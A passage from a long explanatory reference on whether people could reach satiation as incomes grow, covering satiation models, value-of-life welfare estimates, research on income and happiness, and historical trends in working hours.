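The economist Gilles Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, built a model to find out. In his model, the utility a person gets from *c* units of a good is

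*c* − *βc*²/2,

which peaks at 1/*β* units. If *β* is 0.1, ten units are ideal and an eleventh does harm. Total utility is the sum over all goods, and people never tire of variety, so invention can raise utility forever. Saint-Paul assumes this rather than proving it. The economy makes a single kind of output, which people can turn into consumer goods, machines or research that yields new goods.

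Suppose there are ten goods and everyone has ten units of each. A planner could take away one unit of each good, lowering each person's utility by 0.05 per good, or 0.5 in all. Replacing them with ten units of a newly invented good would add 5. Even if research used up the ten units taken away in the first year, people would lose 0.5 that year and gain about 4.5 in every later year. This works because people near satiation lose little from small cuts, and the first units of a new good add the most utility. A planner would therefore always invent enough to keep people from reaching satiation.

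An inventor in a market has to make a profit. In Saint-Paul's model, inventors hold permanent patents, but imitators can copy their goods at a somewhat higher cost, which limits what the inventors can charge. Suppose inventing a good costs ten units of output, and the inventor makes a profit of 0.05 units of output on each sale. If customers buy ten of the good a year, the inventor earns 0.5 units a year, a return of 5 percent. If investing in machines returns 6 percent, nobody will pay for the research.

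The return on machines stays at 6 percent because people who expect to have enough see no reason to save more, so the economy never builds the extra machines that would push the return down. The research would barely reduce consumers' utility, but the inventor can't learn this from prices. Prices in the model depend on production costs and don't change when people stop caring about having more.

Expectations can lead the same economy to either outcome. If people expect many new goods, they expect money to be more useful later, so they save more. The extra saving pays for machines, and the return on machines falls, say to 2 percent. An invention then pays for itself even if customers buy only four units of it a year. New goods arrive, people spread their spending across them, and nobody reaches satiation. If people expect no new goods, they save only enough to reach satiation, the return stays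 high, and no new goods arrive. Either belief therefore proves correct. Both outcomes are possible only if people are patient enough, which in this example means discounting future utility by less than 5 percent a year.

A one-time improvement in technology sets off an investment boom if people expect new goods. If they are already satiated and nothing new is being invented, they instead let their stock of machines shrink, because they need fewer to make the same amount of consumer goods.

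But this trap can't last if productivity keeps growing, because returns on machines would fall until research became profitable. The economy could still end up with people having all they can use of every existing good, but new goods would keep arriving and well-being would keep rising. There would be fewer goods at any time than on the path without satiation. Saint-Paul's model therefore gives little support for expecting demand to stall completely while technology keeps improving.

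When people can also choose their hours, the model can produce either a "consumer society," in which they work full time and never have enough, or a "leisure society," in which they approach satiation and work less and less. Output grows in both, but more slowly in the leisure society. Saint-Paul suggests that the United States and Europe may have ended up on different paths, though he doesn't test this. He also admits that the model can't distinguish a genuine taste for new products from one that businesses have created, so it doesn't answer Galbraith's objection.

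### A ceiling that rises

Trammell gives the idea a simpler form in Forethought's essay on labor as a luxury. He writes the utility of consuming *c* as

*N*(1 − e^(−*c*/*N*)),

where *N* is both the ceiling on utility and a measure of the range of goods available. When *N* is 1, this is the bounded formula from the beginning of this reference, under which someone with eight units, or $160,000 a year, had almost nothing left to gain. The table shows what happens to that person as *N* rises and their consumption stays the same.

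| Ceiling (*N*) | Utility from 8 units | Marginal utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 3.46 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 5.06 | 0.368 |

Invention makes the person better off and also gives them a reason to want more money.

Trammell illustrates this with Mongolia in the year 1000. Economists there could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would always take the same amount of a singer's time, so songs would one day account for nearly all spending. Today songs still account for almost none of it. Trammell's main explanation is that people invented things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

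The banker Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s, but he died in 1836, at 58, of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. Trammell and Jones give this example, which the newsletter Faster, Please! quotes in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*.

Not every new product raises the ceiling. In his talk on new products, Trammell gives the example of a loaf twice the usual size, which does nothing that two ordinary loaves couldn't. Many growth models treat all new goods this way, so enough old goods can always make up for the lack of new ones. Economists often try to correct for a new product by asking how much extra income would compensate people for not having it. But no amount may be enough if the product does something that no old good can.

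Invention keeps people wanting more only if it raises the ceiling fast enough relative to consumption. Under Trammell's formula, marginal utility depends on the ratio of consumption, *c*, to *N*. For someone with two units of consumption when *N* is 1, marginal utility is 0.14. If consumption and *N* both grow tenfold, it stays at 0.14. If consumption grows tenfold and *N* only doubles, it falls to 0.00005. Machines that are very good at making things but only fairly good at inventing them could therefore bring people close to satiation.

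Trammell thinks this is unlikely to happen for an extremely long time, because *N* has risen for so long and advanced AI could invent so much. If new ideas become harder to find, he expects research to take up a growing share of the economy, since more of the old goods can't replace inventions. His view depends on what remains to be discovered, so past inventions give it only limited support.

The way people save and invest hints that they expect the limit on how much they can benefit from spending to rise. Many buy bonds even though stocks have much higher returns, as if extra money would quickly lose its value to them as they grew richer. Yet they also save at modest interest rates while expecting to be richer later, as if money would still be useful to them then. Trammell points out that both choices make sense if people expect better things to buy in the future. He acknowledges that the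 choices also make sense if people expect to develop expensive habits or to have richer neighbors. This evidence therefore doesn't show that invention is the reason.

### Measuring the ceiling from the price of risk

In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones try to measure how much better life has become without first deciding how many horses a car is worth. They use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one life. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. For every 10,000 workers, that is $10 million in extra pay for one more expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

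What people will pay for safety depends on how much they value the rest of their lives and how much they value money. The value of a statistical life therefore equals lifetime utility divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. Nobody can observe that marginal utility, but saving reveals how fast it changes. A person who discounts the future by 1 percent a year and is content with what they save at 5 percent interest must expect a dollar to lose about 4 percent of its usefulness each year. Otherwise they would save a different amount. This gives the formula

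*g*(lifetime utility) = *g*(value of a statistical life) + *ρ* − *i*,

where *g* means the yearly growth rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount future utility, and *i* is the interest rate.

Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0 percent a year in current dollars. Trammell and Jones set *ρ* at 1 percent, and interest averaged 4.7 percent by their measure. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3 percent a year and was about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. If they assume instead that the value of a statistical life rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility rose about fivefold. The standard method, which puts consumption growth into a fixed utility function, gives about a twofold rise. They suggest that new and better goods raised the ceiling on utility, which a fixed function can't capture.

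The fivefold estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use the rate on Treasury bills plus 1 percentage point, because investors accept a lower return on Treasury bills in exchange for their convenience. The table shows the estimate at other rates.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
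| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Raising the interest rate by one percentage point removes nearly all of the gap between the new method's result and the standard one. Raising it by three points implies that life is less than half as good as it was in 1940. The later version, an NBER working paper, reports a rise of more than fivefold and gives the same warning.

The timing is also hard to reconcile with the story about new goods. In the sevenfold estimate, lifetime utility reached 8.7 times its 1940 level by 1980, then fell to 6.9 times by 2024, even though the internet and the smartphone arrived in between. Part of the fall may come from a change in data sources. The values for 1940 to 1980 come from census records of wages in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 value comes from the Department of Transportation. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell had worried that combining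 the two would reveal little. Using only the census series, leaving out 1940 and assuming that people don't discount the future at all, he still finds that lifetime utility more than tripled between 1950 and 1980.

Even a perfect estimate would measure more than new goods, including political freedom, cleaner air and anything that made people more afraid of death. Americans might pay more for safety than their grandparents did because fewer of them believe in heaven, or because they now see dangerous jobs as riskier. Trammell considers these explanations alongside faster growth in utility, and treats the result as a little evidence for each. The result is too weak to show that the ceiling has risen, let alone how fast.

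A study of Sears catalogs gives more direct evidence that official statistics miss improvements in goods. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports that two MIT researchers used AI to read nearly a century of product listings. After adjusting for quality, they found that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold using existing price indexes. But they count a better dress as a larger quantity of dress, so they don't test whether any new product did something that no quantity of old ones could.

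### New goods and the same 24 hours

People need time to use what they buy. Gary Becker (1965) treated that time as a cost of consumption, on top of the price. If someone who could earn $30 an hour spends two hours at a movie with a $12 ticket, the movie costs them $72, including $60 in forgone earnings. With a free ticket, it would still cost them $60. Machines could make every ticket free, but an evening would have no more hours for watching movies.

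The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in *The Increasing Scarcity of Time* (1970) that as people grow richer, they use more goods and spend less time with each. Marginal Revolution's *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023) updates the argument, noting that American output per head has doubled since the early 1980s while the day still has 24 hours. People have turned to things that take little time, such as fast food and television on demand, and they combine activities, such as listening to something while exercising.

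Limited time is a problem for any theory in which adding new goods can raise utility forever. A person awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year. Divided equally, that allows about 58 hours each for 100 pastimes, but less than six hours each for 1,000. If a pastime needs at least ten hours a year to be worth having, nobody can keep up more than 584 of them. After that, a new one can make a person better off only if it is more enjoyable than the one it replaces.

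Whether new goods add to consumption or only displace old goods therefore depends on whether we count hours, spending or well-being. When goods need attention, people who take up new ones have less time for old ones, and the old ones can become worthless. Trammell observes that most people wouldn't go back to slow, bumpy horses even if the rides were free. Spending can still rise, because there is no limit to how much people can spend per hour. Someone who replaces an evening of television with a helicopter tour fills the same hours but spends far more. They may also be better off, but only by as much as the tour is better than the television.

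Some new goods take hardly any time to use, so people can add them to what they already have. A vaccine takes a few minutes, and insulation keeps a house warm while its owner does something else. Antibiotics would have taken very little of Rothschild's time and might have extended his life by years.

Using things takes effort as well as time. In *Utilization burden*, Sun and Tian (2023) count all the physical and mental burdens of consumption, such as learning how a device works or recovering from a heavy meal. In their model, the burden rises with quantity and falls with quality. If it rises quickly enough with quantity, even a planner ends up close to satiation, whereas in Saint-Paul's result a planner can always escape satiation by inventing. Sun and Tian don't measure how quickly the burden grows in practice.

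Longer lives would loosen the limit, because someone with more goods than they have time to use could still want to buy more time. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and Health Spending*, argue that an extra year of life doesn't have the same diminishing returns as extra consumption, since a person can enjoy that year as much as the ones before it. Trammell also mentions treatments that would give people more time by letting them sleep less.

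## Whether more income keeps raising well-being

Trammell and Jones infer well-being from what people will pay to avoid danger. Most researchers ask people how they are doing. Psychologists distinguish life evaluation, which is how people judge their lives as a whole, from emotional well-being, which is how they feel now or felt yesterday. The parents of a newborn may be tired and irritable all day and still rate their lives nine out of ten, so money could affect one measure without affecting the other.

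### A plateau at $75,000

The idea that money stops buying happiness at about $75,000 a year comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They analyzed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled a lot or felt a lot of sadness. It also asked them to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

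People with household incomes between $90,000 and $120,000 reported slightly more positive feelings, and slightly less worry and sadness, than those between $60,000 and $90,000. Above $120,000, Kahneman and Deaton found no clear further improvement. Positive feelings were 0.35 percentage points more common there than in the band below, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ladder scores rose by 0.23 points from each of these bands to the next. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness." The $75,000 figure is the midpoint of the band in which they thought the emotional gains ended. They couldn't compare people at different incomes above $120,000, because Gallup put them all in one group.

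The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that well-being did not plateau as income rose (*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, 2021). He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, an average of about 50 times each, with answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good." Each doubling of household income was associated with an increase in happiness of about 0.08 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ), and the increase was the same above $80,000 as below it. Life satisfaction also rose steadily with income.

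The participants' incomes closely matched the national distribution, but they had chosen to use the app, and only 36 percent were men. About 400 people, 1.2 percent of the sample, had household incomes above $500,000, and Killingsworth treated them as one group. He also found that richer people felt more in control of their lives, which could statistically account for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness. Richer people were also more likely to say they had too little time, as Linder would have expected.

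### What the yes-or-no questions missed

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) traced much of the conflict to Gallup's questions, which could identify unhappy people but not measure how happy everyone else was. A contented person and an overjoyed one would both answer yes when asked if they had felt happy yesterday. At high incomes, people's answers averaged 89 percent of the maximum score for positive feelings, which left little room for improvement.

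Before analyzing the app data, the three researchers guessed that only unhappy people would show a plateau. They tested this by comparing people at the same happiness percentile within their own income groups. Someone at the 15th percentile, for example, is happier than only 15 percent of people with similar incomes. The results supported the guess, though the researchers later decided that their reasoning for it was flawed. The table converts the results into points gained on a 100-point scale for each doubling of income.

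| Position in the happiness ranking | Gain per doubling, up to $100,000 | Gain per doubling, above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 15th percentile | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 25th percentile | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 35th percentile | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, happiness almost stopped rising with income above $100,000. The researchers suggest that their remaining misery may come from things like bereavement or depression, which money does little to relieve. In the middle of the happiness ranking, happiness kept rising at about the same rate. Near the top, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

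All these differences are small. Median happiness was about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much to people's emotions as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

The evidence for a plateau among unhappy people is also weaker than the joint paper suggests. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took its $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it. The joint paper's method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, and it did jump upward there for the least happy people, which is hard to explain. When Arslan fitted flexible curves to the same data, happiness seemed to keep rising with income until about $200,000, even in the least happy group. Too few people earned more than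 that to tell whether the rise continued.

Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the threshold from the data and reached a different conclusion. The best-fitting break was around $200,000, and above it happiness was flat for happy and unhappy people alike. But the method also allows a jump at the break, and only three income groups, about 9 percent of the sample, lie above it. Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions. Happiness very probably keeps rising to around $200,000 for most people, but we can't tell from these data what happens above that.

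### The world's rich and the very rich

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared life evaluations in 155 countries using Gallup's World Poll. They found that a doubling of a country's income per head went with a larger rise in ladder scores above $15,000 than below it. This contradicts several economists' claim that growth brings no more well-being once a country's income passes a threshold somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 a head. Stevenson and Wolfers also compared people within 98 countries, and in 61 of them the gain from a doubling was larger for households above $15,000.

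These results rule out a low threshold, but a high one could still exist. In one American poll that Stevenson and Wolfers used, all eight respondents with incomes above $500,000 said they were "very happy." Eight people is a tiny sample, and "very happy" was the highest answer they could give.

In *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018) used World Poll answers from 1.7 million people to look for a high income above which well-being stops rising. They fitted curves that could bend at several points, and found that life evaluation stopped rising at $95,000 and emotional well-being at between $60,000 and $75,000. These figures are for someone living alone. Jebb and colleagues divided each household's income by the square root of its size, so $95,000 corresponds to $190,000 for a family of four. The income at which life evaluation stopped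 rising varied widely by region.

| Region | Income at which life evaluation stopped rising | Share of respondents above it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | $125,000 | 1.9% |
| East Asia | $110,000 | 1.3% |
| North America | $105,000 | 10.0% |
| Western Europe and Scandinavia | $100,000 | 2.5% |
| Eastern Europe and the Balkans | $45,000 | 1.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $40,000 | 0.3% |
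| Latin America and the Caribbean | $35,000 | 1.1% |

The turning point comes later in richer regions, which we would not expect if people stopped gaining because they had everything money could usefully buy. In Purdue University's *Money buys happiness only to certain a point*, Jebb suggests that it comes later there because people judge their lives by comparison with others. But in most regions only 1 or 2 percent of respondents were above the turning point, so a few people who overstated their incomes could pull down the average there. Jebb and colleagues checked reported incomes against official figures in the United States, Australia and Hong Kong and found no sign of overstatement. The North American result is also harder to dismiss, since a tenth of respondents were above the turning point. Their average ladder score was 7.79, compared with 7.98 at the turning point.

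Killingsworth's 2024 study included much richer people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, it compared his app users with two groups from earlier studies: millionaires around the world and people on the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and people with low incomes. The wealthy were also significantly more satisfied than app users earning over $500,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024).

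This is the best evidence against a plateau at a few hundred thousand dollars, but it comes from separate surveys taken at different times. Only 49 people from the Forbes group responded to the 1980s survey. The surveys of the wealthy also didn't measure how people felt from moment to moment, so the comparison can't refute Bennedsen's plateau in daily emotion. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires for *The Happiness of Millionaires* and found that the richest were only modestly happier than the rest. People who had earned their money were somewhat happier than those who had inherited it, which suggests that success itself may explain part of the difference.

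Work may also offset some of the happiness that money brings. Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work* reports a 2025 study in which Killingsworth found that happiness rose with income during people's free time but not while they were working. UNSW BusinessThink's *More money makes people happier, but not at work* suggests that better-paid jobs may bring more stress and responsibility, which cancel out the benefits of the money. If so, people who got the same income without the job might gain more than these surveys imply. But income may not explain all of the free-time difference, since high earners may also have friends, health or temperaments that make their free time more enjoyable.

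### The Easterlin paradox

Most of these studies compare richer people with poorer ones at one point in time. They don't show what happens when everyone gets richer, as might happen if AI raised incomes across an economy. The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that rich Americans were happier than poor ones, but that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen since the 1940s, despite decades of economic growth. This became known as the Easterlin paradox.

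Becker and Rayo argue that people judge what they have against what their peers have and what they had before, and this could explain the paradox. A Chinese study, *Income and Well-Being*, offers some evidence that people compare themselves with their peers. People with higher incomes were happier and more satisfied, but people in richer counties were not. Those in richer counties did have fewer negative emotions, perhaps because being cold or hungry is unpleasant regardless of what others have. In an interview on the news site KION, Killingsworth told a writer for the CNN newsletter Nightcap, who had raised the idea, that it was "not impossible" that the very wealthy are happy partly because they are so far above everyone else.

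Stevenson and Wolfers reject the Easterlin paradox. With Daniel Sacks, they found that countries became happier as they grew richer, and they saw no point at which this stopped. Easterlin and others still defend the paradox, as Reason (2020) reported. They argue that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions, which can look like an effect of growth, but that the link disappears over ten years or more. Easterlin thinks long-run growth doesn't raise average happiness at any level of income, which is a stronger claim than the one people often credit to him, that growth stops helping once basic needs are met.

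The United States is the hardest case for Easterlin's critics. Stevenson and Wolfers themselves acknowledged in 2008 that Americans had not become happier since the 1970s. Whether this is surprising depends on how much happiness a doubling of income should bring. In Stevenson and Wolfers' comparison of countries, a doubling is associated with a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations in ladder scores, which should be large enough to see in the American record. The gain in Killingsworth's comparison of individuals is only a third as large, so loneliness, inequality or many other factors could have canceled it out. The American record is therefore evidence against large gains from growth, but it doesn't rule out small ones.

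### Giving people money

Experiments and lotteries can show whether money itself makes people better off, because chance decides who gets it. In 1978, Philip Brickman and two colleagues reported that 22 winners of the Illinois lottery were not significantly happier than 22 people who hadn't won. The sample was far too small to detect a moderate gain, though many writers have cited the study as proof that people get used to anything. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald (2007) found that Britons who won between £1,000 and £120,000 had better mental health two years later than people with small wins or none.

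The most informative study is *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and compared winners with players who had the same chance of winning. Large prizes raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations per $100,000, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Kahneman and Deaton had found the same split between how people judge their lives and how good they feel, but they had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, which the Swedish researchers did not.

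Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn studied smaller sums in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (2022). Two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each to spend within three months, while another 100 people received nothing. The recipients became happier than the comparison group and were still happier three months after the spending period ended. Gains were three times as large in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as in the four richer countries, but they were detectable in households earning up to $123,000. Dwyer and Dunn recruited only on Twitter. They followed participants for just six months, so the study can't show whether the gains lasted longer.

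A longer American experiment had less encouraging results. It gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller et al., 2024) reports that stress fell at first, but the money no longer improved mental health after the first year. The results may differ from those for lottery winners partly because the recipients knew the payments would end, whereas a lottery winner can keep the prize.

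None of these studies resolves the Easterlin paradox, because they made some people richer without raising the incomes of those around them. *Your Gain Is My Pain* (Haushofer and colleagues, 2015) came closer to testing it in Kenya, and found that people became less satisfied with their lives when a charity gave large sums to their neighbors. The drop in satisfaction was temporary, and it didn't extend to measures such as stress or depression.

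### What a logarithm implies

Most studies that find no plateau find that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income brings the same gain. An extra dollar therefore raises well-being a third as much for a household on $60,000 as for one on $20,000.

Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, draw the opposite conclusion from the joint study, arguing that an extra dollar is worth no less to people with high incomes than to people with low ones. This confuses the gain from doubling income with the gain from an extra dollar. For a dollar to be worth as much at $500,000 as at $50,000, doubling the higher income would have to raise well-being ten times as much as doubling the lower one. The joint study did find that, for the happiest people, doubling income raised well-being more above $100,000 than below it, but it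 describes this as a small change to an already small effect.

A logarithmic relationship also means that very large increases in income bring modest gains in happiness. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. If income per head grew 30 percent a year, far faster than any country has sustained, it would rise a thousandfold in about 26 years. In Killingsworth's data, the four doublings between $15,000 and about $250,000 go with five more points of happiness on a 100-point scale. At that rate, ten more doublings would add about 12 points.

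Nobody has data on a typical person with a thousand times today's income, and existing data fit a distant ceiling on well-being about as well as a logarithm, in which each doubling of income adds the same amount. Suppose instead that each doubling adds 90 percent as much as the one before, so that well-being approaches a ceiling (a case of bounded utility). The table sets both patterns so that well-being rises by five points between incomes of $15,000 and $240,000.

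| Household income | Gain since $15,000 if each doubling adds the same | Gain since $15,000 if each doubling adds 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| $60,000 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| $120,000 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| $240,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $480,000 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| $246 million | 17.5 | 11.2 |
| $252 billion | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 14.5 |

Up to $480,000, the two columns never differ by more than about a third of a point. Killingsworth's study had only about 400 people above $500,000, too few to reliably detect a difference that small. But the two patterns have very different implications for someone a thousand times richer. Both are consistent with Killingsworth's statement in *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (Nautilus, 2023) that he had good data up to about $500,000 and strongly suspected that happiness would "keep rising for a while."

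The surveys' fixed answer scales also limit how much improvement they can record. In the 2010 Gallup data, each doubling of income was associated with a rise of roughly half a point on the ladder, and the average American's rating was 6.76. At that rate, seven doublings would take that person to the top rung, 10, so the logarithmic relationship must eventually break down in surveys like these even if well-being has no limit. Moving from 9 to 10 may also represent a larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6, in which case the benefits of money diminish more slowly than the surveys suggest.

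### Why happiness may not predict spending

Even if happiness leveled off at an income of $200,000, people with more than that might keep increasing their spending. Kahneman and Deaton's respondents above $120,000 rated their lives more highly than people just below that income, though their daily emotions were much the same. They may have bought things that mattered to them but didn't improve their daily mood, such as a child's education or a safer retirement.

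People who get used to luxuries also have a reason to keep paying for them. A family may feel no happier two years after moving to a larger house, but it might be miserable if it had to move back. A survey would then find no lasting gain in happiness, even though the family kept paying the larger mortgage.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, Killingsworth says that if extra money brought diminishing gains to the wealthy, "we’d expect them to eventually stop chasing higher incomes." But if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, each extra dollar already brings the wealthy less. They could still have reason to keep earning, because they can also earn more dollars in an hour. Suppose two people work the same hours and spend all they earn, one on $50,000 a year and the other on $1 million. An extra dollar adds a twentieth as much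 to the richer person's well-being, but that person earns twenty times as many dollars per hour, so an extra hour of work adds the same amount to each person's well-being.

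## Whether richer societies have chosen to work less

Higher hourly pay gives workers a reason to work less, because they can afford more free time (the income effect), and a reason to work more, because each free hour costs them more in lost pay (the substitution effect). Becker and Rayo think Keynes overlooked that cost. A lottery prize produces only the income effect, because it leaves the winner's hourly pay unchanged. If people choose their own hours, the trend in hours shows which effect is stronger.

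The two effects cancel if the benefit of income grows logarithmically, because an extra hour of work then adds the same benefit at any rate of pay. If hours fall as pay rises, the value of extra money may be falling faster than a logarithm implies. Working hours could therefore help show whether the benefit of income keeps growing logarithmically or reaches a ceiling, which happiness surveys can't yet show.

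### The record since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, estimated working hours in 14 countries that are now rich. In 1870 the average worker worked 3,131 hours a year, or 60 hours a week with no weeks off. By 2000 the average was 1,627 hours a year.

| Hours per worker per year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
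| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

The figures up to 1913 are the least reliable because they are based on an American government survey of firms and leave out farm work. In the United States, the eight-hour day and five-day week were typical by 1940. Our World in Data's *Working more than ever* attributes most of the later decline in working hours to vacations, holidays, leave and earlier retirement.

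Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked have fallen by a little under 0.5 percent a year across countries, a rate that halves them in about 150 years. They treat the postwar United States, where hours per adult show no downward trend, as an exception. Economists had long based their models on the American case, assuming that the income and substitution effects of higher wages cancel out. Boppart and Krusell conclude that the income effect is slightly stronger.

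In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) extended the record to the whole world and back to 1800. They estimate that when output per hour rises by 1 percent, hours fall by about 0.15 percent. At that rate, when productivity doubles, people work about 10 percent less and produce about 80 percent more. Productivity has risen about 24-fold since 1800 and people now work 35 to 40 percent less, so output per person has risen about 15-fold.

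Poor and rich countries today show a similar pattern. In *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016) found that adults work an average of 28.5 hours a week in low-income countries and 18.9 in high-income ones. Their estimate of how much hours respond to productivity is also 0.15 percent.

Taken at face value, this number implies a distant limit on how much consumption can benefit people. Suppose that people live on their wages, choose their hours freely and find free time no more attractive than their grandparents did. After productivity doubles, an hour of work buys twice as much, yet they work less. The value of an extra dollar must therefore have at least halved, even though they consume only 80 percent more. If benefit grew with the logarithm of consumption, consumption would have to double before the value of an extra dollar halved. If the pattern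 continued forever, each doubling of consumption would add at most about 88 percent as much benefit as the one before, and the total benefit would never pass a fixed limit. This is close to the example in the discussion of happiness, in which each doubling added 10 percent less than the one before. But people may not choose their hours freely, and free time may have become more attractive.

Working hours can differ a lot between countries at similar levels of wealth. In 2023 workers, including part-timers, averaged 1,343 hours in Germany, 1,799 in the United States and 2,207 in Mexico, according to figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cited in Databoks' *Mexico, an OECD Country with the Longest Working Hours*. Olson (2026), in *The countries that work the most hours produce the least per hour*, shows for 40 economies that longer hours usually go with lower productivity,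 but the United States combines long hours with high productivity.

Between 1985 and 2016, average annual hours per worker fell 18 percent in Japan and 16 percent in Germany but only 3 percent in the United States, according to OECD figures in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labor institute JILPT. The OECD warns that its figures suit comparisons over time better than comparisons between countries.

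### Workers, adults and lifetimes

Hours per worker can fall while people as a whole work more. Suppose a husband works 40 hours a week and his wife has no paid job. If she takes a job for 20 hours a week, average hours per worker drop from 40 to 30, but average hours per adult rise from 20 to 30. Boppart and Krusell show that hours per worker in the United States kept falling after the war, and that hours per adult held steady only because a larger share of adults took jobs.

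Paid hours also leave out schoolwork and housework. A woman who replaced ten hours of washing and cooking with ten hours in an office would appear in the employment figures as working more, though she had no less free time. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis, in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009), measured paid work, schoolwork and housework in the United States. Over the twentieth century, paid work fell by 4.7 hours a week per adult, housework changed little, and schooling and homework rose by less than two hours, so Americans gained some leisure. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), used time diaries and found larger gains after 1965. By 2003, men had gained at least six hours of leisure a week, mostly by doing less paid work, and women had gained at least four, mostly by doing less housework.

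The decline looks largest over a lifetime, because people now start work later, retire earlier and live longer. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok as saying that work took up about 30 percent of a person's life in 1870 and takes up about 10 percent today. The modern figure matches a career of 40 years at 1,750 hours a year, which comes to 70,000 hours, or 10 percent of the hours in an 80-year life. Part of the fall, though, reflects longer lives, which came from better health rather than a decision to work less.

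### How far hours are from fifteen a week

In 1929, the year before Keynes published his essay, full-time workers in Huberman and Minns's 14 countries averaged 47.8 hours a week. To fall from 48 hours to 15 by 2030, the working week would have had to shrink by about 1.2 percent a year. The table shows where a 48-hour week would end up at various rates of decline found in the data.

| Rate of decline | Percent a year | Week in 2030 | Year it reaches 15 hours |
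|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours, 14 countries, 1913–1929 | 1.10 | 16 hours | 2036 |
| Annual hours, Germany, 1929–2000 | 0.53 | 28 hours | 2150 |
| Annual hours, 14 countries, 1929–2000 | 0.44 | 31 hours | 2192 |
| Annual hours, United States, 1929–2000 | 0.30 | 36 hours | 2324 |

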